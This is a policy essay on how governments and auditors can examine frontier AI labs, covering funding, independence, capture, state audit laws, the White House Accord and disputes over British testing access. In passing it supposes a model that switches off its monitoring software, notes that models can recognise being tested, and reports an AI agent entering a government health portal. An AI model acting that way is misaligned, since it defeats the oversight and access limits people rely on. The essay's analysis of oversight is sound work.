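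Governments could also borrow experts. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wants them to come to CAISI for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Secondments suit this field because knowledge of how labs train models goes out of date quickly. But a person who expects to return to a lab has a reason not to upset it, and the agency keeps losing people just as they become useful. Limits on examining a former employer would help with the conflict of interest, but would also keep some people away from the models they know best.

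Contractors give an agency more flexibility. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts from universities and private firms for busy periods. They also describe mixed teams of officials, appointed experts and senior people from the lab under examination. Such a team would learn faster than officials working alone, but it would also let the lab's staff influence the findings, which outside checking is supposed to prevent.

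AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian legislators that closing the talent gap would be "a pretty lengthy process". In his testimony on openparliament.ca, he recommended that governments first hold companies more accountable and let independent experts see how the companies develop their models. His advice is consistent with governments starting by reading the labs' evidence, which needs the fewest people.

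### Paying for everything else

A fee on labs could provide a regular income. The FDA has charged drug companies fees since 1992, and American nuclear operators pay most of the cost of regulating them. If six labs shared the $84 million that the Institute for Progress wants for CAISSI, each would pay $14 million a year, about 0.1% of what OpenAI was spending on research and development in 2025. But fees can come with deadlines. In exchange for its fees, the FDA agreed to time limits on drug reviews, and it renegotiates them with the industry every five years. A lab paying for an AI examiner would probably ask for deadlines too, and examiners find fewer problems when they are rushed.

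Voluntary gifts would create a worse dependence because a company could withdraw them after a harsh report. The EPIC Act carries this risk, as the bill would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work. The Institute for Progress favours using the foundation for fellowships and partnerships, but wants public money to fund CAISI's core work.

NIST could also move funds from its other laboratories without waiting for Congress. The institute estimates that about 70% of NIST's main research account is flexible. But the administration wants to cut spending on those laboratories from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, according to Gates and Szakal. Money moved to AI would therefore come from programmes already facing cuts.

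Public supercomputers can reduce an agency's computing bill, but they are most useful for research on open-weight models. A closed model normally runs on computers the lab chooses, so repeating tests on it still depends on the lab or its cloud provider. The Institute for Progress's plan budgets computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, which works out at under $6 million a year. That would pay for about 14 inquiries like the one into the Hugging Face attack, but not for training anything close to a frontier model.

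AI systems that do research are much cheaper than people for some work. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues cost about $4 an hour, compared with around $175 for an employee who costs $350,000 a year. A government could use them to try hundreds of repairs on open-weight models. It would still need experts to choose the problems and to notice when the agents had wrongly accepted their own results. The best agents also run on the labs' models, so a lab could cut off the service or raise its price. An error shared by a lab's models could also affect both the tests and the analysis. Using an open-weight model avoids this dependence but may produce worse research.

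### Whether to expand the US centre

The Institute for Progress argues for expanding CAISSI, citing how unprepared the US government was for Mythos. It says the White House put together a task force in the days after Mythos's release, and the agency that protects critical infrastructure still had no access to the model weeks later. The institute estimates that CAISSI could run basic evaluations and set simple standards for $26 million a year. For $84 million, roughly the price of one F-35 fighter jet, CAISSI could employ around 185 people and carry out all the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan gives it, including regular tests of American and foreign models and research on hidden backdoors.

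The estimate is a reasonable starting point, but it depends on the institute's optimistic assumption that a finished set of tests will last many years before it needs a major update, which would free engineers for other work. Models improve too quickly for tests to last that long, and some can recognise when they are being tested.

Anyone can use published government research, which may not be true of private audits. Senator Ted Budd (2026) made this argument in a letter to the White House, citing CAISSI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which help businesses decide what to avoid. A comparison with Britain also supports expanding CAISSI. According to Transformer, the safety reports for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISSI. CAISSI may still have found some, because each lab decides what goes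 into its report.

Congress has been more cautious. The main bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what it would require. Kratsios agreed in July that the centre could use more resources. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reported that in January, however, he wanted it to concentrate on standards.

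### The argument for private auditors

Private auditors can hire quickly, pay market salaries and specialise in one kind of test. They can also grow when labs release more models, whereas a public agency may wait a year for its next budget. Competition gives them a reason to develop better methods, as long as somebody rewards accuracy. But if a lab chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor may earn more by being lenient.

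Stein and colleagues would therefore leave standard benchmarks and reviews of a lab's management and security mostly to private firms under public supervision. They want public bodies to take part directly when a test concerns a critical risk and needs deep access or secret information. They reason partly that a public body, though slower, could probably keep up with the number of audits because there are only a few frontier labs. Private firms would struggle to replace public bodies in some areas, because a realistic test for nuclear or biological weapons may draw on classified knowledge.

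By one estimate, a country the size of the United States might need hundreds of public auditing staff. The figure is rough because it is scaled from other industries to an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024, and demand for audits may not track the industry's size. Even so, CAISSI would be too small for the public share of the work, and the EU's safety unit probably would be as well.

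One section of a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISSI license and supervise independent verification organisations, private auditors that check labs against public safety goals. Each frontier lab would have to use one but could ignore its recommendations. The draft would also authorise $100 million for CAISSI, five times the amount in the narrower bill.

Licensing private auditors would let a small agency cover more models, but its staff would still have to know enough to catch a bad audit. Licensing also wouldn't create many new experts in the short run. Lawfare describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even smaller than the EU AI Office's own team, so a government that sends work to private firms may have to compete with them for the same few people.

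## Who appoints, pays and can overrule the examiners

Even a skilled examiner achieves little if the lab can hire someone gentler next year, or if an official can stop the findings from reaching anyone. People tend to speak of examiners as either independent or not, but independence has at least four parts, and an examiner can have some of them without the others:

- Who appoints the examiners, and who can dismiss them?
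- Who pays them?
- Can they publish what they find without permission?
- Does anyone have to act on their findings?

The British government appoints and pays UK AISI's staff, so a lab can't fire them for a harsh report. But a lab can stop giving the institute its models, and nobody has to act on the findings. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked for nonprofits but depended on OpenAI for their invitation, computing credits and permission to publish non-public information.

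### Capture and political control

Capture happens when an oversight body comes to favour the interests of those it oversees. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation and get it designed for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. A few companies each have a great deal at stake in a rule, while each member of the public has very little, so the companies put far more effort into influencing the regulator.

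Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. Officials who get most of their information from a lab may come to see problems the way the lab does, and some will hope to work there. AI policy is a small field, and people in it change employers often. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's frontier AI law, notes that one of its writers has since moved to Anthropic, an adviser to OpenAI, and another writer to the state office that receives labs' incident reports. These moves don't show that any of them was biased.

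A different danger is that politicians use an oversight body for their own ends, by choosing examiners for their loyalty, hiding findings or punishing a company they dislike. Some political control is legitimate, because how much risk the public should accept is a political question, and voters should be able to remove the people who answer it badly. Companies can also get their way by lobbying politicians, without influencing the examiners.

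Protecting examiners from political control can make capture by the labs worse. Fixed terms, for example, make it harder for a minister to remove an examiner who embarrasses the government, but also harder to remove one who has grown too close to the labs.

### The US centre in 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as head of the US testing centre, then called CAISI. Transformer attributed his removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. The White House may also have worried that Burns would go easy on his former employer, but it could have dealt with that conflict of interest by keeping him away from Anthropic's models. A background at a lab evidently didn't rule people out, since the centre's head of AI safety came from OpenAI.

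In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, part of its website describing the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. By November, according to the Associated Press, the centre's staff were reporting to the White House.

The centre's technical advice also seems to have had little influence on the decision to block Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, even though the centre had apparently tested the technology only days earlier. According to Transformer, the outcome depended on a contest among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Such accounts are hard to verify. The centre still had some role, because it tested Anthropic's new classifier before the government lifted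 the controls.

An agreed standard might have given the examiners more influence. One source told Axios, for *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, that the government might have avoided export controls if it could have graded the severity of jailbreaks. Without such a standard, people with access to the president can dispute what a test result means. It can also become unclear who made a decision. OpenAI negotiated with the government before widely releasing GPT-5.6, yet the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release.

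None of this required cutting the centre's budget. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in Congress, would give the centre a legal basis and make it harder to abolish, but a president could probably still choose a compliant head. UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but according to Transformer it has more influence, partly because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. That influence could disappear under a prime minister who didn't want the advice.

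### Boeing employees and the 737 MAX

Aviation has a well-documented case of examiners who depended on the company they examined. Manufacturers' employees do part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) certification work, and the FAA used to appoint them individually. In 2009 it authorised Boeing as an organisation instead, and from then on Boeing chose which of its employees would do the work. They represented the FAA, but Boeing paid and managed them.

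Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty reading from a single sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated and published *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in 2020.

The committee found that in 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might have meant more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had judged the result catastrophic. According to the committee, employees representing the FAA knew about this and didn't tell the agency.

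In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, also found signs of undue pressure in 2019. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked under the arrangement, and the FAA office overseeing them had a few dozen staff.

The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical specialists at Boeing's urging, including on how well the 737 MAX's rudder cables were protected from engine debris. The government paid those managers, so public funding alone doesn't prevent regulatory capture.

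Delegation still has serious defenders. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. A committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in 2020 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, and it supported keeping delegation. That finding is a reasonable defence of the people involved, but it reflects less well on the process.

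In December 2020 Congress passed a law that kept delegation but gave the FAA back some control over appointments by requiring it to approve each delegate. The law also prohibited manufacturers from interfering with the delegates' work. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing, which still paid the delegates' salaries, could still retaliate against them through decisions about pay and layoffs.

Outside auditors are less exposed to company pressure than Boeing's delegates, because a lab can't demote them. AI oversight would come closest to Boeing's arrangement if a short-staffed government authorised the labs' own safety teams to test models on its behalf.

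### Auditors who need the labs' business

Supporters of independent verification organisations, which are licensed private auditors, think private firms will understand the technology better than officials do. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls this arrangement "regulatory markets". The main objection, made in AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, is that under most proposals the labs would choose and pay their own auditors.

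Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with labs so that the labs keep working with them. CalMatters reported the remark in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

An invented example shows how this pressure could outweigh the threat of losing a licence. Suppose an auditor expects $5 million in future profit from a lab, and a harsh report would make it 40 percentage points likelier to lose the contract. Honesty then costs it $2 million on average. Suppose also that its licence is worth $20 million, and that there is a 5% chance of officials catching a lenient report and revoking the licence. Leniency then costs only $1 million. Honesty pays only if:

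chance of losing the licence × value of the licence > added chance of losing the contract × future profit from the lab

Officials would therefore have to catch more than 10% of lenient reports. But if the state assigned the auditors and the lab had no say in whether they were rehired, an auditor would lose nothing by writing a harsh report, and even a small chance of being caught would be enough to deter a lenient one.

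Experimental evidence from pollution control supports this approach. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally hired their own auditors. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants polluted less. The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't show how much assignment would achieve alone. Rechecking a chimney's emissions is also easier than determining whether an AI model is deceptive.

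### What the audit laws require

California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, lets the state designate independent verification organisations but doesn't require any lab to use one. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows these auditors to accept payment from the companies they assess, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for designation, and its working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies. Designated auditors report to the agency and the legislature every year on their methods and funding, but they don't have to include their findings on any particular model.

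Labs' main incentive to use these auditors is legal. If someone sues a company over harm from an AI model, the fact that an approved type of audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says this wording is unclear but suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

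AB 1405, signed the same day, regulates anyone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state law on AI. The law requires these auditors to be on a public register from 2029. They may not audit their own earlier work or accept a job with a company while auditing it, according to Mondaq and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier draft would have barred them from joining the company for a year afterwards. Auditors give their reports to the company, and the law's official digest lists no duty to publish them. An executive order has moved the start of the register to 2027 and the deadline for SB 813's criteria from January 2028 to May 2027.

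Illinois went further in July 2026 and became the first state to make audits compulsory. SB 315 requires the largest labs to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that auditors need technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The lab must also give them the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

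| | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a lab have an audit? | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Who hires the auditor? | The lab, if it wants one | The company, if it wants one | The lab |
| What does the audit cover? | Risks from a model or system | Controls needed to comply with state law | Whether the lab follows the rules on safety frameworks, including its own framework |
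| Who receives the findings? | The law doesn't specify | The company | The lab in full; the state and the public with redactions |

The Illinois audit checks a lab largely against a framework that the lab wrote, so vague promises make it easier to pass. The lab also redacts the report before sending it to the state, and may remove trade secrets and material that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The lab has to keep a copy of the full version, but DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) found no provision that explicitly gives any state body the right to see it. An attorney general might get it through a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect that the redactions hid something.

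Congress is considering a federal version. The FRONTIER Act, which succeeded the draft Great American AI Act in July, would require the largest labs to hire licensed auditors who report to federal overseers. The overseers would see the results, but the labs would typically still choose and pay the auditors.

California may also tighten its rules. In November 2026, the state government recommended compulsory independent checks throughout a model's training, development and use (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). CalMatters reported that, under the recommendations, the state would also consider assigning auditors itself. Auditors would have to give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Together these changes would fix most of the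 weaknesses in the current audit laws, but the legislature would have to pass them.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far chosen a voluntary arrangement. According to Crowell & Moring, the Accord of September 2026 commits six companies to four layers of checking: internal controls on models during training and use, an internal team to make sure those controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board to oversee the other three.

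The companies met administration officials on 3 December and set dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and its board committee "will aim to" have met to review compliance.

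Four weeks is enough time to sign a contract with an auditor but probably not to complete even a limited audit. The company also hires and pays the auditor, who reports to the company's board. The agreed schedule sets no date for publishing the results, and nobody has to tell anyone outside the company if the auditor finds something alarming.

Directors on a board committee can see anything in the company and tell the chief executive to stop a release the same day. An internal audit team also gains some protection by reporting directly to the board instead of to managers, as *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* explains. But directors answer to the company's owners, who may want the release. Even a board with unusual powers can lose a confrontation. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid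 with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

### What the European Commission can do

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models without the labs' consent. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the evaluation can include access to the source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the lab to reduce the risk. It can also order a lab to restrict a model or take it off the European market.

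The Commission can fine a lab up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while the maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a lab for refusing access to a model. The lab can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

The Commission can use these powers to make a lab act on a finding, but it doesn't have to. A scientific panel of independent experts can formally alert the EU AI Office to a dangerous model, and the Commission then decides whether to act. The Commission also promotes Europe's AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. Europe's examiners are therefore well protected from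 the labs but still exposed to political pressure.

### Other ways to organise the examiners

The table compares the main designs. Details would depend on the law that created each body.

| Design | Who appoints? | Who pays? | Can the examiners publish freely? | Must anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency without powers (CAISSI) | The administration | Taxpayers | No | No |
| Government agency with powers (European Commission) | The Commission | Taxpayers | No, the Commission decides | The lab, if the Commission orders it |
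| Commission with fixed terms | Usually an elected leader, with the legislature's consent | Taxpayers or industry fees | Usually | The lab, if the law allows orders |
| Licensed verification organisations | Usually the lab, from a licensed list | The lab | Usually not | Usually not |
| Industry body under federal supervision | Labs hold seats; the agency approves independent directors | The labs, through fees | Within rules the agency approves | The lab, or it risks fines or suspension |
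| Liability insurers | The lab chooses its insurer | The lab, through premiums | No | The lab, or it may lose its cover |
| Lab board committee | The lab's board | The lab | No | Managers, if the board insists |

A government agency can use classified information, and voters can hold somebody responsible for what it does. Its main weakness is that politicians who don't like its findings can usually hold them back, a problem the US centre ran into.

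The traditional American remedy is a commission whose members serve fixed terms. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members with staggered five-year terms, and at most three can belong to one party. A president therefore can't normally replace them all at once. But this protection depends on presidents respecting it or courts enforcing it, and in June 2025 Trump dismissed commissioner Christopher Hanson before his term ended. Fixed terms also don't prevent a commissioner from favoring the industry in the hope of working there afterwards.

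California has considered creating an AI commission at least twice. A proposed ballot measure, which the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed in January, would create an independent AI safety commission to regulate frontier AI companies. An earlier version of SB 813 included a commission to set standards for auditors, according to the California State Assembly. The final law gives that work to the Government Operations Agency, which is part of the governor's administration.

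In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) proposes copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. The firms must join, and their fees give FINRA a budget of $1.3 billion. In Thomas's version, each major lab would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors. Small rule changes, such as a new benchmark, could take effect at once, and a federal agency could reverse them. The body could fine a lab or suspend a model.

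The best argument for this design is that a rule binding every lab removes much of the competitive disadvantage of delaying a release for more testing. A law could also protect the labs from antitrust claims when they agree on such rules. The Accord gives them no such protection, and Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination on the pace of AI development.

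The obvious objection is capture, because the labs would help write their own rules. Thomas replies that labs already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal body would at least make that influence public. He also expects a dozen members to be easier to watch than the thousands of brokers among whom the fraudster Bernie Madoff could hide. But with so few members, four or five labs could account for most of the fees and expertise, and staff would then find it hard to suspend any of their models. Competing labs might also agree on rules that suit them all.

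Insurers have a better reason to be strict, because they lose money when they underestimate a danger. AI Frontiers argues for making labs buy liability insurance for this reason. An insurer could charge a careless lab more or refuse to cover it. If insurance were compulsory, a refusal would work much like a ban.

Insurers have little financial reason to prevent losses above the policy limit. According to Thomas, private insurers of American nuclear plants offer only $500 million of cover, and the government provides a further tier because insurers struggle to cover catastrophes. An AI insurer with the same limit would pay only 5% of the cost of a $10 billion disaster. Insurers also need data on past losses to set prices, and there have been no AI catastrophes. Cyber insurers took decades to reduce their customers' risks, mostly by insisting on basic precautions such as timely software updates.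 Insurance could probably improve a lab's ordinary security in the same way, but it is poorly suited to finding new dangers.

### Where a bad finding could disappear

Suppose that soon after a lab releases a model, examiners find that in 2% of long tasks it switches off the software that monitors it. The lab replies that the test was unrealistic and that a fix would make the model less useful.

If the examiners work for the US centre, the lab hears about the fault first and can decide whether to repair it and whether to mention it in its next system card. The centre's staff might want to warn the public, but the administration can refuse to let them publish. The staff can brief the White House, but officials there may care more about competition with China or their relations with the lab. If the lab resents the episode, it can decline to provide its next model. The lab, the Commerce Department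 or the White House could therefore suppress or ignore the finding without breaking a law.

An auditor working under the Illinois law might not find the fault until the yearly audit, months after the release, and the fault might fall outside the audit's scope. The auditor can report a violation if the lab promised in its safety framework to keep monitoring switched on, but there may be no violation to report if the lab promised only to "consider" appropriate monitoring. Even if the auditor includes the fault, the lab can redact the details on the ground that they would help attackers, which might well be true. The attorney general then receives a redacted report with a general explanation of the redactions, and the lab can hire a different auditor the next year.

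The lab would find it harder to delay the European Commission. Its AI Office could demand the test records, repeat the test with its own experts and fine the lab for refusing access. But the Commission would still have to decide that the concern was serious and well supported, and the lab would dispute that. The office can open talks in which the lab offers to fix the problem itself, and these could take months while people keep using the model. Senior officials might also let the case stall to avoid a trade dispute.

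A publication deadline would make it harder to suppress the finding in any of these ways. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. AI examiners could have a similar right. They would sometimes have to withhold the method of exploiting a fault, because some faults take longer than 90 days to fix, but they could still announce that the fault exists and that the lab hasn't fixed it.

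## Trust between labs, governments and the public

Publishing a finding helps only if readers have good reason to believe it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures on trust, argued that "restoring trust" is the wrong goal. Trust is an attitude, and people can hold it towards a person or body that isn't trustworthy. Trusting a fraud is worse than trusting nobody, so the goal should be for people to place their trust where the evidence supports it.

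O'Neill defines trustworthiness as honesty, competence and reliability in a particular task. A parent may trust a teacher to teach a child to read but not to drive the school minibus. Similarly, a lab might be trustworthy in reporting a model's test scores but not in deciding whether to postpone its own launch.

She also doubted that transparency would cure distrust. People who know that everything they write will become public may write less candidly, and readers can't judge most of what they receive. She thought deception damaged trust more than secrecy did. If she is right, a lab can keep some secrets from the public and still deserve trust, as long as somebody competent sees them and is free to object.

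### What labs and governments risk

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the lab's safeguards, and the lab can't get the copy back. Training methods can also leak without any bad intent, for instance when an examiner takes a job with a competitor.

Labs also have reason to fear how governments will use a finding. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it said that the US government, UK AISI and others had attacked them for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, as Quartz reported. Days later, Amazon's chief executive passed on a researcher's report of a jailbreak to the administration, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, and the export controls followed. Anthropic disputed that "a narrow potential jailbreak" justified recalling a model with hundreds of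 millions of users, as Hendrix (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, recounted. Other labs could reasonably conclude that they should show outsiders less. (It wouldn't have helped Anthropic to turn away government testers, since the report came from another company.)

A government may test a different version of a model from the one the public gets. In April 2025 Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation to LMArena, a public ranking, and released a different version. Meta had labelled the entry experimental, but many people took its high rank to apply to the released model. A lab can also cite a government's involvement in testing. Anthropic's statement about the thousands of hours of testing may have been accurate, but a customer could easily have read it as official clearance, which UK AISI doesn't give.

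### Secure sites and confidentiality rules

At a secure testing site, examiners use a lab's model on isolated computers and take away only what the site's rules allow. Britain has tried something similar with telecoms equipment. From 2010, the Chinese company Huawei paid for a centre in Oxfordshire where security-cleared staff examined its source code, and a board led by a senior British cyber official later oversaw their work. The centre kept the code confidential, but in 2019 the board published a report that described serious flaws in Huawei's engineering and offered only limited assurance about its products.

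But the staff could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. People examining AI models could partly solve this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. If the weights on the lab's servers produce the same hash as the weights at the test site, they are almost certainly identical. The examiners would still need to know that the lab had computed the hash on the right servers, and would have to check the model's instructions, tools and classifiers separately.

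Confidentiality rules are a cheaper way to protect companies' secrets. American federal employees can go to prison for leaking a company's trade secrets, and the EU's AI Act requires officials to protect them. These rules deter careless or disloyal officials, but they won't stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing secrets.

Officials can also apply confidentiality too broadly. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government doesn't give "a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute has good security reasons to hide how it attacks a model, but the security benefit of hiding which companies let it test models already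 on the market is less clear.

### Protecting those who report faults

Since 1976, American aviation has protected people who report their own mistakes. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident can report it within ten days to a system run by NASA, which removes the pilot's name. Pilots can be candid because NASA has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration then normally waives any penalty if the mistake wasn't a crime and didn't cause an accident.

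An AI law could do the same for labs by waiving fines for faults that they report promptly and in good faith. It should still let officials order a repair or a pause, because otherwise a lab could report a dangerous fault and carry on. So the waiver wouldn't remove a lab's biggest fear, a restriction like the one on Fable 5. Published thresholds for when a finding leads to a restriction would probably reassure labs more.

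The British government plans to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Neal Swaelens, who runs a security company, told the magazine that reporting rules will achieve little unless companies can see what their agents are doing. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal in June 2026, and the public learned of it only in September.

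Employees sometimes know about problems that their managers have missed or would rather hide. Until May 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements under which departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped this condition after journalists exposed it. That June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for "a right to warn". They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, while many dangerous things labs could do were legal. California's SB 53 fills part of this gap by protecting some reports of serious danger, and the EU AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025.

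Staff can also speak publicly, as two Anthropic researchers did in September 2026 when they warned that AI could kill everyone. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. The public can learn from such statements what some insiders believe, but outsiders can't check them. A protected channel is more useful because employees can use it to give records to someone who can check their claims.

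Whistleblowers also make it riskier for a lab to deceive an examiner. Suppose that 20 employees know about a deception and that each has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Legal protection that doubled each person's chance to 10% would raise the chance of at least one report to 88%. But if only three people know, the same protection raises that chance from 14% to 27%. Whistleblowing will therefore become a weaker safeguard if labs hand more of their work to AI agents, because fewer people will know what happened.

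### The dispute over British access

UK AISI's early access to models began as a promise that Parliament never turned into law. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were "committed to give early or priority access" for safety research, as Tech Monitor's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* reported.

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a small set of vetted American organisations, which left out UK AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had "made clear" that nobody outside the United States had the model. He also wrote that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access in the United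 States and abroad as soon as possible.

The White House's role in the dispute is known only from unnamed sources. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Its sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official (CNA, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). The official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model" (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*). A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

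Based on sources in both governments, the request very likely happened. The sources don't establish that it was why Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier, though Anthropic's mention of coordination with the government suggests it was.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed course after lobbying by Narayan. The next day Narayan said that UK AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". The Indian Express pointed out in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, and Narayan spoke of working to "retain" it. Argon is a Google model, and the reported request didn't name Google, so his example didn't prove that OpenAI and Anthropic were cooperating again. UK AISI gave better evidence of OpenAI's cooperation on 1 December, when it published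 tests of the new GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither announcement shows whether UK AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It may have been longer, because Anthropic had already left the institute out on 1 September.

According to the official cited by Politico, Washington made the request because it wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. That reason is defensible, but a delay that lasts beyond a model's release defeats the purpose of testing it beforehand.

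In this case, the pressure to withdraw access apparently came from the lab's own government, whereas the usual worry about voluntary access is that a lab will withdraw it to avoid criticism. British ministers had to regain access through diplomacy. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that Narayan, asked how long the new arrangement would last, said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

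A British law requiring access would have helped only partly. It would give labs a reason to refuse requests like the White House's, because they could otherwise lose British customers. But Mythos 5.1 wasn't on sale in Britain, and a British law can hardly compel an American company to export a model that the US government wants kept in the country.

### What the public thinks

Several surveys cover people's views of labs, governments or both. The Pew Research Center is an American polling organisation, Ipsos is an international polling firm, and the Ada Lovelace Institute is a British body that studies data and AI. The questions below are paraphrased.

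| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, published April 2025 | 5,410 American adults, in August 2024 | How much confidence do you have in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly? | Little or none in the government: 62%; in companies: 59% |
| Pew, published October 2025 | More than 28,000 adults in 25 countries | How much do you trust your own country to regulate AI effectively? | At least some trust: median 55%; India 89%, US 44%, Greece 22% |
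| Ipsos, 2025 | About 23,000 adults in 30 countries | Do you trust your government to regulate AI responsibly? | Yes: average 54%; US 31% |
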